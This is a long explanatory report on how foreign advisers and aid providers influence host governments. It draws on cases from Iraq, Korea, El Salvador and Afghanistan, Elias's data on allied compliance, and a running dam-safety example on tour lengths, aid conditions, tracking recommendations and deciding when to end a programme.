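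Organisations can also struggle to lengthen tours. The State Department drew up 18- and 24-month postings divided between Afghanistan and Washington, but its bureaucracy resisted and the scheme failed. Staff who might have stayed on voluntarily had to decide soon after arriving, before they knew the job. A provider could instead wait until an adviser has served six months, then ask both the adviser and the counterpart whether to extend.

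Overlapping one adviser with the next may do nearly as much good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host needs an adviser for four years and each newcomer takes four months to become useful. Four advisers on one-year tours would lose 16 months between them, and two on two-year tours would lose 8. Now suppose that each of the one-year advisers after the first arrives a month before the predecessor leaves, and that the introductions cut the settling-in time to two months. The predecessor covers the first of those months, so each of the three handovers costs only one month of useful work. The total loss is:

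4 + 3 × 1 = 7 months

That is slightly less than with two-year tours, but it costs three extra months' pay. Two-year tours with an overlap would lose only 5 months. A month together might save less time than assumed here, especially if the counterpart disliked the old adviser. The new adviser may then do better to arrive after the old one has left.

A written handover is cheaper still, but SIGAR was surprised to find that very few people in Afghanistan had time to leave their successors a note about the job or were required to. It recommends that agencies consider requiring detailed exit memos, keeping them in a searchable database and making new arrivals read them. The US Agency for International Development already had a procedure for such memos but did not require them.

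A memo cannot convey know-how that people learn only through repeated contact, but it could have prevented the second order of trucks. The dam engineer's memo might list the advice given, who accepted it, what the inspectorate has promised to do and which officials to see about the operator's water-level records. The engineer should write it throughout the posting, because farewells will fill the last week, and give the chief inspector a copy of everything except confidential remarks about people. The inspector can then correct it and show it to the next engineer who proposes starting again.

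## Influencing the people who do hold power

Longer tours and better training do little when a decision-maker understands the advice but has reasons to reject it. Military advisers often face this problem. A battalion commander may agree with a foreign adviser that the army should promote its best officers, while the prime minister keeps promoting the most loyal ones.

### Four levels of influence

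In *The Cult of the Persuasive*, a study of American military assistance, Metz (2023) describes four ways to influence a host country's leaders, each based on a different assumption about why they ignore advice.

| Level | What the provider does | Why it assumes leaders ignore advice | At the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Gives information and training | They want the same result but do not know how to get it | Explain the flood forecast to the energy minister |
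| Persuasion | Argues, sets an example, builds friendships, gives aid without conditions | They misjudge their own interests or do not trust the adviser | Argue that a flood would end the minister's career |
| Conditionality | Makes some of the aid depend on what they do | They understand the advice, but following it would cost them too much | Pay for replacement electricity only if the water is lower |
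| Direct command | Puts its own people in charge | No argument or incentive will be enough | Take over the dam |

Providers can combine the levels of influence, and usually start with teaching. Unconditional aid counts as persuasion because it relies on the host feeling obliged to return the favour. Liberia's foreign controllers had some of the powers of direct command, because they could block payments but not order them.

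### The Iraqi Army

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led coalition disbanded Iraq's army and began building a new one. By 2011 the United States had spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces and sent tens of thousands of people to train and advise them. In June 2014 the army's Second Division collapsed when a few hundred Islamic State fighters in pickup trucks attacked Mosul.

To study how the advisers had tried to influence Iraqi leaders, Metz drew on more than 100 interviews, 317 oral histories from advisers who had worked inside Iraqi units, and newly declassified military documents. The word "pressure" often appeared in written records without explanation, so Metz asked the advisers exactly what they had done. Metz also interviewed fourteen retired Iraqi generals, partly to check the Americans' accounts.

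The advisers had seen commanders keep "ghost soldiers", men who never turned up, on the payroll and take their wages. Some commanders showed little interest in training. The advisers had also seen Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki bypass the chain of command to give units direct orders, and exclude competent Sunni officers in favour of loyal Shia ones. These practices weakened the army but helped al-Maliki hold on to power and guard against a coup.

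General George Casey, who led the coalition forces until early 2007, met al-Maliki three times a week and tried to persuade him that a professional army would protect the government better than a loyal one. When the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, asked for stronger pressure, Casey refused because he believed that an adviser in a sovereign country should leave such decisions to its prime minister, and al-Maliki continued as before.

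General David Petraeus was willing to make American support conditional. While he was in charge of building the Iraqi forces, Ayad Allawi, then interim prime minister, wanted personal control of an elite counter-terrorism force. Petraeus threatened to end American support for the force, and Allawi gave up the idea. Later, as Casey's successor, Petraeus refused to provide resources for rebuilding police commando brigades until the government replaced commanders who were corrupt, incompetent or easily intimidated. The government removed many of the worst. The next two American commanders went back to persuasion and had little success.

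Metz attributes this reliance on persuasion to the US Army's own interests. The Army wanted to prevent civilian interference, protect its main job of fighting, and keep the training programme running smoothly. Friendly relations with Iraqi officers helped the programme look successful. Suspending a training course would disrupt the Army's schedules, and a public quarrel might draw attention from Washington.

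The Army's reports were similarly favourable. One adviser described forces in south-eastern Iraq that were controlled by Shia militias and sponsored attacks on local people. Their official assessment was still "green" because they had enough men.

In training, advisers learned to avoid coercion and held practice dinners with Iraqi food and interpreters. Yet most spent only about nine months advising in Iraq, and in 2005 the Army left the job off its list of posts that officers needed for promotion. The short tours suggest that the Army was not serious about gaining influence through friendship, since advisers presumably needed more time to make friends.

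Metz's explanation is persuasive about the short tours and inflated reports, but less so about individual generals' decisions. Casey may simply have believed that coercing an elected prime minister was wrong. Metz allows for sincere belief as well as career motives, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Petraeus was also in the Army but behaved differently, so the Army's interests cannot fully explain what its generals did.

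### Why leaders resist, and when threats work

*Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, 2017) treats military assistance as a principal-agent problem. The provider, as principal, gives a task to the host, an agent that has different interests and knows more about the work. *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (Biddle, 2017) explains the problems that differing interests, monitoring and enforcement each create.

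Leaders of weak states often have more to fear from their own officers than from insurgents or foreign armies. They protect themselves by promoting loyalists, setting up rival security forces and letting officers profit from corruption. The skilled, independent army that the United States wants could be the greatest danger to them.

American military aid also tends to go to countries whose interests differ from America's, while countries such as Switzerland and Canada rarely need it. Biddle cites research showing that the United States is less likely to give such aid to countries that vote with it more often at the United Nations.

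Monitoring is difficult because providers usually send advisers to avoid sending a large force, which leaves few people to check how the host uses the aid. Even when the host's accounts are honest, they may not show what the aid made possible. If the United States buys the army's trucks, the host can spend the money it saves on rewarding political allies. The provider also cannot simply pay for results, because a well-run army may lose a battle through bad luck.

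Enforcement depends on the provider convincing the host that aid will stop if it refuses to reform and continue if it agrees. Biddle argues that these two promises tend to weaken each other. If the provider constantly threatens to stop aid, the host may expect to be abandoned even after it reforms, but constant reassurance gives it little reason to change.

A simple calculation shows how the two promises interact. Suppose aid is worth 100 to a leader and reform would cost that leader 30, in lost supporters and a greater risk of a coup. If the leader is sure that aid will continue after reform, complying is worth 100 − 30, or 70. If p is the chance of losing the aid after refusing, then refusing is worth 100 × (1 − p). The leader complies only when:

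70 > 100 × (1 − p), or p > 0.3

So the leader has to believe that the chance of losing the aid is above 30 per cent. The provider's real intention makes no difference unless the leader believes it.

Now suppose the leader also doubts that aid will continue after reform. If q is the chance that it will, the leader complies only when:

100q − 30 > 100 × (1 − p), or p + q > 1.3

Suppose the provider starts with p at 0.2 and q at 1, so the total is 1.2 and the leader refuses. The provider then makes loud public threats. These raise p to 0.5, but they also make the leader doubt the provider's loyalty, so q falls to 0.7. The total is still 1.2, and the leader still refuses.

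Conditions on aid are weaker when the leader can get aid elsewhere. If a rival power could replace the lost aid with help worth 60, the leader would lose at most 40 by refusing. Even a leader who trusted the first provider completely would then comply only if the chance of losing its aid were above 75 per cent. Biddle notes that Iraq could turn to Iran in this way. If reform is likely to bring a coup, it may harm the leader more than losing all the aid would, and then no threat to withdraw the aid will work.

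### Korea and the use of direct command

South Korea shows how much a leader's interests can change. Its army did badly when North Korea invaded in June 1950, and the invasion threatened to destroy President Syngman Rhee's government, so a weak army became more dangerous to him than a strong one.

The United States took command of South Korean forces and later took control of their personnel policy, so that competent young officers could replace old factions. American advisers controlled units' budgets and, according to Metz (2023) in *Why Security Assistance Often Fails*, used supplies and appointments as incentives for Korean officers to follow their direction. By January 1953, according to Biddle, South Korean units held 59 per cent of the front line and inflicted half of the enemy's casualties.

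Metz (2021), a doctoral thesis also called *The Cult of the Persuasive*, compares Korea with Vietnam and Iraq and concludes that the United States does better when it is willing to use all four levels. But South Korea was invaded and had nearly 3,000 American advisers, large amounts of equipment and a foreign commander at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from conditions.

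Direct command of troops also raises a problem that a foreign accountant general does not, because a foreign general can order a host's soldiers to their deaths without answering to their families or the host country's voters. Rhee accepted this when the alternative was conquest, but few governments would do so in calmer times. The US Army's academy for advisers now prohibits direct command.

### Sixteen episodes in El Salvador

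*Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (Ladwig 2016) compares conditional and unconditional aid in El Salvador, where a civil war lasted from 1979 to 1992 and killed 75,000 people. The United States supported the government against left-wing rebels, but also wanted it to hold elections, redistribute land and prosecute the leaders of death squads. The landowners and officers who dominated the country had much to lose from these reforms.

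Ladwig identified sixteen episodes in which the United States tried to influence the Salvadoran government. Each such episode begins with the host opposing an American demand, according to NDU Press's (2018) description of Ladwig's later work on several countries. Three of the sixteen were cases of inducement, or unconditional aid meant to win cooperation, according to Ucko's review of the study (*Article Review 69*, 2017). The other thirteen involved conditions, which Ladwig found more consistently effective.

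American policy towards El Salvador changed several times. In a 2016 interview with Good Authority, *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*, Ladwig says President Jimmy Carter's administration used conditions to press for elections, with some success. Ronald Reagan's administration switched to inducement, but by 1983 had accepted that this was not working. That December, Vice President George H.W. Bush secretly visited the country and told its leaders which reforms they had to make to keep American aid.

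Reforms followed, and in 1984 Salvadorans elected José Napoleón Duarte as president. The United States then dropped most of its conditions. Reform stopped and political violence increased. Under George H. W. Bush, the White House made aid conditional again, this time on peace talks and the prosecution of the murderers of six Jesuit priests. Salvadoran compliance was again fairly high.

This sequence is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, because much of the Salvadoran elite stayed in place while American policy changed. But the end of the Cold War could explain both the new conditions and the government's cooperation. Ucko points out that it made Washington more willing to press for a settlement, and Biddle thinks it also helped make a settlement possible, along with exhaustion on both sides.

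The sixteen episodes were not randomly assigned to one approach or the other. Officials may have set conditions when they expected them to work, which would make conditions look more effective than they are. With only three cases of inducement, one different outcome would change its success rate by 33 percentage points. The episodes also influenced each other, since a government that has seen Washington back down once will fear the next threat less.

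It is not always clear who was complying, either. Ucko notes that Duarte had limited control over the army and faced opposition in the legislature, while Reagan's White House often resisted conditions that Congress wanted. Towards the end of the war, the United States set conditions on military aid but continued economic aid. Like the dam inspector, a president in Duarte's position might have wanted to comply but lacked the power to do so.

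Hazelton (2017), in *Take the Money and Run*, draws on documents from the time and interviews with participants to argue that Salvadoran elites resisted American pressure for reform, that the government survived by using terror against civilians as well as insurgents, and that chance did much to decide the outcome. This is partly compatible with Ladwig's less bleak account, because a government can hold an election to satisfy Washington while its soldiers go on killing villagers. Ladwig studied whether the government met particular demands, and Hazelton studied why it survived.

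Conditions can also force a host to follow bad advice. In 1984 the US aid agency pressed El Salvador to adopt unpopular austerity measures, and the government complied. Ucko considers the measures unsuited to such a fragile economy, which grew by only 1 per cent between 1984 and 1989. In a study of influence this counts as a success, although the measures brought thousands of people out to protest.

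### 460 requests in five wars

The political scientist Barbara Elias collected a much larger set of cases. She found 460 specific requests to host governments in five wars by going through thousands of American, Soviet and Indian government documents, a process she explains in *Methodology*, a chapter of *Why Allies Rebel* (Elias, 2020). She lists 106 requests in *The USA in Iraq*, 148 in *The USA in Afghanistan* and 105 in *The USA in Vietnam*. Another 21 are Soviet requests to the Afghan government from 1978 to 1980, which leaves 80 from India's intervention in Sri Lanka in the late 1980s.

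*The Critical Ally*, an earlier study of the same number of requests from the same wars, found that hosts fully complied with about a third of them, partly complied with another third and left the rest unfulfilled. The proportions were very similar from war to war, which makes it hard to blame defiance mainly on difficult individuals such as al-Maliki.

Elias explains compliance by asking whether the host wants the policy and whether the provider could carry it out alone. The combinations lead to different behaviour:

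| | The provider could do it alone | The provider needs the host |
|---|---|---|
| The host wants it | The host tends to let the provider do the work | The host tends to comply |
| The host does not want it | The host tends to take part, so that the provider does not go around it | The host tends to refuse |

A host that agrees with its provider may still do nothing. Elias's *The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (2017) examined 144 American requests from Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan and found that hosts left the work to the United States 45 per cent of the time. Spatafora points out in a review of the book that the provider has the most influence when it could act alone on something the host dislikes. The dam is a much harder case, because the minister does not want to lower the water and the foreign engineer cannot do it instead.

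In 1980 the Soviet Union stopped asking its Afghan partners for reforms and used its own agents in Kabul to carry them out, according to the chapter on that war in *Why Allies Rebel*. This was direct command of a whole state. Danger from an enemy can also change a host's behaviour, as when South Vietnam's compliance rose sharply after the communists' Tet Offensive of 1968. But the danger may have to be extreme. Metz notes that war from 2014 to 2022 did not lead Ukraine to fix its corrupt system for buying weapons, and that reform came only after Russia's full-scale invasion.

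These figures are valuable because they include failures as well as famous successes. But they do not show that threats cause compliance, because Elias could compare requests that differed in the host's interests but could not assign those interests or the conditions at random. The data also cover only requests that officials chose to make and wrote down, so hopeless ones may be missing. And a simple count gives the same weight to an easy decree and a campaign against corruption.

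International Affairs Review's *Why Allies Rebel* explains that the book also examines four interventions by smaller powers, as a partial check against relying on unusual cases. But all nine of the book's cases were major military interventions. An ordinary aid project has far less power over a host, so it should not expect the host to comply, even partly, with two-thirds of its requests.

### The debate over conditions

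The main practical objection to conditionality is that hosts often do not believe threats to withhold aid. Ladwig observes that a president who goes on television to call a government's survival vital to the United States can hardly expect that government to fear losing its aid. Pakistan had little to fear in 2009, when only about 10 per cent of its American military aid depended on its conduct. In 2011 Congress extended conditions to all non-humanitarian aid, but they were so broad that Pakistan could always seem to be making progress. The Obama administration also cited national security to avoid suspending the aid.

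A provider may need the host more than the host needs it. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, Elias notes that the United States depended on its partners for local knowledge, legitimacy and the ability to pass laws. It could not easily replace them, and it could not leave until they took over security. The host knows that the provider will eventually leave. In Porter (2019), *Coercing an Ally*, Elias explains that local allies worry about insurgents returning to take revenge on anyone who helped the foreigners, so their caution can be sensible even when they want the same outcome as the provider.

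Metz replies that providers have choices between total support and total abandonment. A general can delay weapons for one division or refuse to form a new brigade, and repeated dealings give the provider chances to show that it keeps its word. Al-Maliki feared an American-backed coup. After coming second in the 2010 election, he also knew that he needed American support to stay in office. American commanders kept reassuring him when they could have used his fear to bargain.

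Biddle and colleagues suggested that conditions worked for Petraeus in 2007 because the extra American troops in Iraq made monitoring easier and threats more believable. Metz points out that Petraeus had used a threat successfully against Allawi years before those troops arrived. Metz also argues that poor monitoring cannot explain the general reluctance, because advisers knew about the ghost soldiers and the promotions of loyalists throughout the war.

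That answers only part of the monitoring objection. By Metz's own account, advisers' bad news often turned into favourable reports before it reached Washington. Enforcing a condition requires somebody with authority to declare that the host has failed to meet it, and many officers had good reasons not to. In Udaipur, supervisors likewise accepted the nurses' excuses. Hosts can also reform only on paper. Metz says this seldom fools advisers, but payments can continue even when advisers know a payroll is false.

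Al-Maliki's fears show that a credible threat might have worked, but not that the United States could have carried out a large one without undermining its own plan to leave, which depended on an effective Iraqi army. Petraeus's few successes involved much smaller threats. Iraqi officials confirmed parts of his account, but nobody can know what would have happened without the threats. The results also may not have lasted. Biddle reports that as violence and American troop numbers fell after 2007, al-Maliki began replacing the few apolitical officers the Americans had managed to install.

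Supporters of persuasion worry that threats will destroy the trust that advice depends on. *Advising War* (Chinchilla, 2021) draws on archives and interviews about El Salvador to argue that advisers can use personal relationships to gradually change counterparts' approach to human rights and to the army's role in politics. This is plausible, particularly for officers who can act on their new views without permission. But the United States was also setting conditions during much of that war, so it is hard to credit friendship alone for any change.

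Metz calls it a myth that conditions generally backfire, but Iraq offers too few examples to settle the question. Most advisers there left after nine months, so their experience is not a fair test of long friendships. Casey's regular meetings with al-Maliki are better evidence against relying on friendship, at least when a leader believes that reform threatens his hold on power.

A provider can also ask for less. Elias recommends accepting local allies' limits and focusing on shared interests, and thinks Cuba did this more successfully in Angola in the 1970s because it had fewer resources and less ambition to remake the state. This avoids many futile arguments but sometimes means giving up the most important reform.

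On balance, the evidence supports placing conditions on aid to get leaders to take specific actions that don't risk their survival. Conditional aid seems more effective than unconditional aid for this purpose. There is much less reason to think that conditions can give a government a lasting interest in an honest army.

### Conditions that do not punish the counterpart

The aid an adviser can most easily withhold often goes to the counterpart. The dam engineer could stop training the inspectorate's staff or take back the new seepage gauges. Suppose this help is worth 100 to the chief inspector but only 10 to the energy minister, who would lose 30 by lowering the water. The minister would still be better off keeping the water high, even if doing so were certain to end the help. The inspector would lose 100 because of the minister's decision, and the dam would be more dangerous than before.

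A provider needs to find something the decision-maker values. In Korea, advisers reported problems with a brigade commander to their own superiors, and a senior adviser raised them with the commander's superior. Aid to the brigade could depend on the commander improving or leaving. This put pressure on someone who could act, but ordinary soldiers might have suffered if the aid stopped.

For the dam, the provider could offer the energy ministry a weekly payment towards replacement electricity during the rains. The ministry would receive it only if the water stayed at least four metres below full, according to a gauge both sides could read. Payments would stop if the water rose above that level and resume when it fell again.

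Suppose the minister values each payment at 10 and loses 3 from a week of low water. The minister still has to believe that the chance of losing the payment is above 30 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. But it is much easier to believe that a provider will skip one payment than abandon a whole country. A mistake would also do less harm and be easy to correct. However, other ministers may start waiting for an offer before they act on their own dams.

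Ucko reports that Ladwig recommends clear outcomes, simple measures and deadlines. A condition such as "Keep the water four metres below full from 1 May to 30 September" would meet this standard. Before setting the condition, the provider should check that the minister can order the water lowered. It should not make flood warnings, safety equipment or the inspectorate's training conditional on the minister's compliance.

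The announcement should come from someone who controls the money and has enough rank to deal with the minister, such as the ambassador or the head of the aid agency. A private meeting is usually the best place to start, because it lets the minister agree without appearing to give in to foreigners. Everyone on the provider's side who could release the money needs to support the condition first. Otherwise the minister may ask another official for the money or wait for the next ambassador.

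Someone other than the engineer should deliver the condition and decide whether the minister has met it. Otherwise, officials might start hiding bad news from the engineer, as they might from an adviser who controls money. The minister may still suspect that the inspector asked for foreign pressure, so the provider should first ask the inspector privately about this risk. Relying on a gauge that everyone can read also avoids the need to use information the inspector gave in confidence.

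Many providers have nothing suitable to offer or withhold. Few have a reward as large as membership of the European Union, which the EU used to get some candidate countries to close nuclear reactors. A small dam-safety agency might instead ask a development bank to make the water level a condition of a loan for a new power station. If the bank will not enforce the condition, the agency is better off not asking for it, because the minister would learn that such conditions are safe to ignore.

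## Measuring results and deciding when to leave

Most advisory programmes aim to improve something harder to measure than the water level behind a dam, such as the quality of a dam inspectorate. A country has only one dam inspectorate, so nobody can compare it with an identical one that had no adviser. Its results also depend on the budget, the rainfall and the energy minister, none of which the adviser controls.

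Results are even harder to see when the aim is to prevent rare disasters, such as dam failures or nuclear reactor accidents. A dam with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten years. If good advice halves the yearly risk, the chance of survival rises to about 95 per cent. Ten years without a failure are therefore likely whether or not anyone takes the advice.

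Reports and training courses are much easier to count. They are also safe targets for a provider, which can produce as many as it likes without anyone in the host changing anything. For the same reason, they are poor evidence that a programme is working.

### Following a recommendation to the end

A better method is to follow each recommendation through the host and record how far it gets.

| Stage | What counts at the dam | What a low figure suggests |
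|---|---|---|
| Given | The engineer recommends in writing that the water come down four metres | The adviser has too little time or access |
| Agreed | The chief inspector endorses the recommendation in writing | The counterpart disagrees or does not understand |
| Adopted | Someone with authority issues an order, and it stands | The counterpart lacks power, or a reason to use it |
| Enforced | The gauge shows that the water is lower | People further down can ignore the order |
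| Still in force a year after the adviser leaves | The operator lowers the water before the next rains without a reminder | The change depended on the adviser or on one supporter |

A counterpart who lacks power will typically agree with most of the advice, but the host will adopt very little of it. Satisfaction surveys miss this gap because a counterpart who cannot act may still enjoy the course and think highly of the adviser.

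Low adoption can also mean that the counterpart has the power to act but no reason to use it. The paperwork often shows whether power or motivation is missing. If the chief inspector signed an order and the minister overruled it, the inspector lacked power. If the inspector praised the idea for a year but never drafted an order, the provider should look at the inspector's incentives. However, some officials don't bother to sign orders that they expect a minister to cancel, so a missing order may still reflect a lack of power.

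When a host adopts advice but does not enforce it, the obstacle is probably lower in its hierarchy, as in Rajasthan's police stations. To measure enforcement, the provider needs evidence from a source other than the officials responsible, such as a gauge or a bank record. Cases in which somebody powerful objected to the rule are the most informative, because a rule that suits everybody is usually easy to enforce.

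The last stage needs a return visit. Programme budgets usually end when the adviser leaves, so the provider should set aside money for the visit at the start. If possible, the visit should come after an election or a change of minister. An evaluation of a municipal governance project for USAID, the American aid agency, found better rubbish collection and street lighting. But staff often changed when the municipal administration did, which put the new knowledge and equipment at risk.

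### Tax advice and water pipes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, also advises them on tax. Tax is a favourable subject for an adviser because the finance ministry usually wants the revenue and has considerable power to raise it.

*A Time to Build* (Chami, Darkey and Williams, 2021) examined IMF tax advice, measured in working days, and tax revenue as a share of GDP (the tax ratio) in 115 countries between 2000 and 2018. After allowing for differences in income and trade, it found that 10 per cent more advice was associated in the long run with a tax ratio about 0.4 per cent higher, for example 15.06 per cent of GDP instead of 15 per cent. Other versions of the calculation gave figures between about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent.

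The long-run estimate for low-income countries was 1.2 per cent, which would raise the same country's tax ratio to 15.18 per cent. But the estimate comes from only 19 countries. In the same calculation, higher incomes were associated with lower tax ratios, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Darkey and Williams (2025), in *Technical assistance, consumption tax nexus*, studied value added tax (VAT) in 103 countries and found that 10 per cent more advice raised VAT as a share of GDP by about 1 per cent. The Center for Global Development post gets the units wrong and reports this as 1 percentage point. If a country collects VAT worth 5 per cent of GDP, a 1 per cent increase takes it to 5.05 per cent, while an increase of 1 percentage point, which is twenty times as large, takes it to 6 per cent.

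Even the correct figures can imply large revenue gains. In a low-income country with a GDP of $10 billion, tax revenue of $1.2 billion and two full-time advisers, 10 per cent more advice would be 48 days a year, since Chami and colleagues count 240 working days as one full-time year. Those days would bring in another $14.4 million a year at the estimate for low-income countries, or about $4.6 million at the estimate for all countries.

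Returns that high warrant some suspicion, because a government that has already decided to raise more tax is more likely to ask for advice, and its revenue might have risen anyway. To deal with this, Chami and colleagues also ran a version that used a country's participation in an IMF loan programme and its membership of a regional advice centre to predict how much advice it received. This method works only if participation and membership affect revenue through advice alone, which is doubtful because IMF loans often carry conditions about revenue. The advice probably helps, but nobody knows how much it would achieve without the loans.

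*Does Technical Assistance Matter?* (Marcano and Ruprah, 2009) separates the effect of advice from the effect of money. Chile's Neighbourhood Improvement Program and Guatemala's Social Investment Fund paid for local water and sewerage works, and some local governments also received technical help. Marcano and Ruprah matched similar local governments, then compared changes over time in those that received both money and help with those that received only money. The help improved results beyond what the money achieved, by 4 to 20 per cent according to the Center for Global Development. Because the help cost little compared with the grants, Marcano and Ruprah consider it a way of "getting more for less".

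Matching can account only for differences that researchers have data on, so the local governments that received help may have been more motivated or better run than those that did not. They also had money for the pipes. The finding is encouraging for an adviser whose counterpart has a budget, but of little use if the counterpart is still waiting for the finance ministry to respond about funding.

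*The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, judged the Fund's advice and training "broadly effective" between 2012 and 2020, while acknowledging that their effects are difficult to assess objectively. Officials in host countries praised the quality of the help, but they nearly always received it free.

In 2021 the same office had found that this help was not associated with more success in carrying out the structural reforms that IMF loans required. These reforms often need the consent of parliaments and other ministries, which may explain why advice made less difference to them than it seems to make to tax. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also describes loan timetables that demanded too much of officials in Moldova, Ukraine and Sri Lanka. Governments missed deadlines or reversed reforms once the loan programme ended.

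### The Afghan forces without American support

In Afghanistan, by contrast, the United States could not tell what its spending had achieved. According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), Congress appropriated about $144.7 billion for reconstruction between 2002 and mid-2021, including nearly $90 billion for the Afghan security forces. Those forces quickly collapsed when the American military left. The government's fall in August 2021 exposed a weakness that "years of confident assertions of progress" had concealed.

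Part of the reason was that American agencies rarely monitored their programmes well enough to understand what they achieved. They also set unrealistic deadlines and prioritised spending money quickly. Spending is as easy to count as training courses, and an agency that has spent its budget on time can report success even if the Afghan army is still weak. The Americans in Iraq had made a similar mistake when they rated militia-controlled units "green" because they had enough men.

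Better auditing would not have solved this, because a programme can buy the right trucks at a fair price and still build an army that cannot operate alone. SIGAR identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse, about a fifth of the money appropriated. Auditors cannot examine every contract, so the real figure may be higher.

The measures did not show how the forces would perform without American support. A provider can partly test this before it leaves by withdrawing some of its help. At the dam, the engineer could stay away for one month of the rainy season, reachable by telephone in an emergency, and then check whether the staff had read the gauges and issued warnings. A similar test with an army would be much more dangerous. Testing one quiet district might also give too hopeful a result, since the rest of the country would still have support.

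The collapse doesn't prove that the advisers taught the Afghans nothing, because the United States withdrew its troops as well as its advice while the war was still going on. Several former senior officials also told SIGAR that the ambitious goals may never have been achievable, and SIGAR warns against assuming that better methods can make up for a mistaken premise. If the officials are right, the United States needed a way of deciding to stop more than it needed better advisers.

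### Gains too small to see

Demanding proof of results can also lead providers to close good programmes. A 5 per cent gain in a large ministry's productivity can be worth far more than an adviser costs, but the Center for Global Development calls such a gain "essentially impossible to observe". It accepts that donors may never know whether a particular project worked.

The statistics bear this out. Suppose a ministry's measured output varies by about 10 per cent from year to year for reasons unrelated to the adviser. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of ministries needed in each group, with and without advisers, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent gain:

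16 × (10 ÷ 5)² = 64

That makes 128 ministries in all, far more than most governments have. For a gain of 20 per cent, the same formula requires four ministries in each group, one-sixteenth as many. Researchers can find small effects in firms because there are so many firms. The Center for Global Development cites a study that used every business transaction in Belgium over 20 years and found that hiring consultants raised labour productivity by 4 per cent.

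The Center for Global Development adds that productivity growing by 5 per cent a year doubles in 14 years. That is correct, but an adviser who improves a ministry by 5 per cent has not made it improve by another 5 per cent every year. The gain will still be 5 per cent after 14 years if it lasts, but it may fade, as the gains in the Nigerian clinics did.

The harder objection is that a useless programme would look the same. If an adviser costs $500,000 a year and might produce a gain worth $5 million, a 10 per cent chance of success justifies the expense. No provider could show from the ministry's output that the chance was below 10 per cent, so the argument could be used to justify almost any programme, including one that had changed nothing in twenty years.

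Asking host officials how much they value an adviser gives some indication of the adviser's usefulness. In a survey by the Center for Global Development, education officials in 35 countries were on average indifferent between a $33 million aid project and a $30 million project with a full-time adviser, which implies that they valued the adviser at about $3 million. However, the officials were not spending their own money, and they may have wanted an adviser to do the work as much as to improve it.

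Both sides can accept a more modest test. A 5 per cent gain has to come from changes such as quicker payments or cheaper purchasing, which can be seen even when their combined effect cannot. The provider should name these changes before it starts. If none of them is in force after two years, it has little reason left to believe in a gain it cannot see. A provider with many advisers can also pool their results. The Center for Global Development says that not every project needs an impact evaluation. Any project can still record what happened to its advice.

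### A log of 40 recommendations

Suppose the dam-safety agency runs a two-year programme at the inspectorate and makes 40 recommendations. The engineer logs the date of each one, who has to act on it, the date of any decision and the evidence that the decision took effect. A year after leaving, the engineer returns to finish recording this evidence.

| Who had the power to act | Given | Agreed by the inspector | Adopted | Enforced | In force a year later |
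|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief inspector alone | 18 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Chief inspector, if dam operators obey | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Energy minister | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finance ministry | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 37 | 23 | 17 | 13 |

Using only the totals, the provider might report that the inspector agreed with 37 recommendations and the host adopted 23 of them, or 58 per cent. The programme would then seem reasonably successful and the counterpart cooperative.

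The rows suggest three different decisions. The inspector adopted 15 of the 17 agreed recommendations that required no one else to act, and most of those lasted, so the engineer can hand this work over. Dam operators obeyed two of the inspector's six orders. Fines might help, but more advice on writing orders would not. The two ministries adopted only 2 of the 13 recommendations that the inspector supported. Training at the inspectorate is unlikely to change that, so the provider should either find a way to reach the ministers or stop spending the engineer's time on those subjects.

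The overall success rate can also rise because more of the recommendations are ones that a counterpart can carry out alone. If the agency's next 40 recommendations included 30 that the inspector could carry out alone, four for the operators, four for the energy minister and two for the finance ministry, the same rates of adoption would produce about 29 successes. The overall rate would rise from 58 to 72 per cent, although nobody had gained any power. Counting all recommendations equally can also mislead, because lowering the capital's reservoir might prevent more damage than the other 39 together. The log should therefore include a rough estimate of each recommendation's importance.

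Before giving advice, the engineer should write down who has the power to act on it, because afterwards it is tempting to blame every failure on the minister. The IMF's *Mid-Term Evaluation Revenue Mobilization Thematic Fund (RMTF)*, which assessed a fund for tax advice, provides a precedent. For each of its recommendations, it considered the likely cost and effect and whether the IMF itself could carry it out. It concluded that all of them were under the IMF's control. Few advisers to a dam inspectorate have that much control over whether their recommendations are carried out.

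### Agreeing when to stop

A log is useful only if the provider acts on what it shows. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that a country's record of using advice seemed to have little influence on how much more it received. But in 2013 the IMF at least temporarily wound down its help with revenue administration in Cambodia because the authorities had decided not to follow its advice. In Guatemala it scaled back advice from headquarters but not from its regional centre. More often the IMF kept advising because staff wanted to stay engaged with a government or because the country was important or fragile.

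Those can be good reasons. A government that ignores advice this year may want it after an election, and an adviser who has left will need time to regain people's trust. But if the purpose is to stay in touch, the provider should say so and pay for a visit every few months instead of a full-time post.

Rules are easier to agree before anyone has a job to protect. For the dam, the provider and the inspectorate could set them out in the engineer's mandate, with a review after twelve months:

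- If staff have carried out a task correctly for six months without help, the engineer stops working on it.
- If the inspector has agreed to a recommendation and the minister has not decided, the head of the provider has three months to obtain a written answer. Without one, the engineer drops the subject and the programme shrinks.
- If the engineer is still doing the flood calculations and the inspectorate has assigned nobody to learn them, the provider either admits that it is filling a vacancy or ends the work.
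- If the minister uses the engineer's presence as evidence that the dam is safe, or the host withdraws access to the water-level records, the provider leaves after putting its warning in writing.

Any extension should need a new purpose and a new end date. Someone who does not manage the programme should make the decision.

Such rules can stop a programme that was merely unlucky. If the minister has a 25 per cent chance of accepting each of eight recommendations, and the decisions are independent, the chance of accepting none is 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent. But one minister's decisions are closely connected, so eight refusals may amount to a single piece of unfavourable evidence about that minister, and a change of minister is a reason to review the decision to stop.

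A minister who dislikes the engineer could also exploit the rules by doing nothing until the provider gives up. The second rule therefore ends only the work on the blocked subject, so that the inspector still gets help with seepage measurements even if the minister won't discuss the reservoir.
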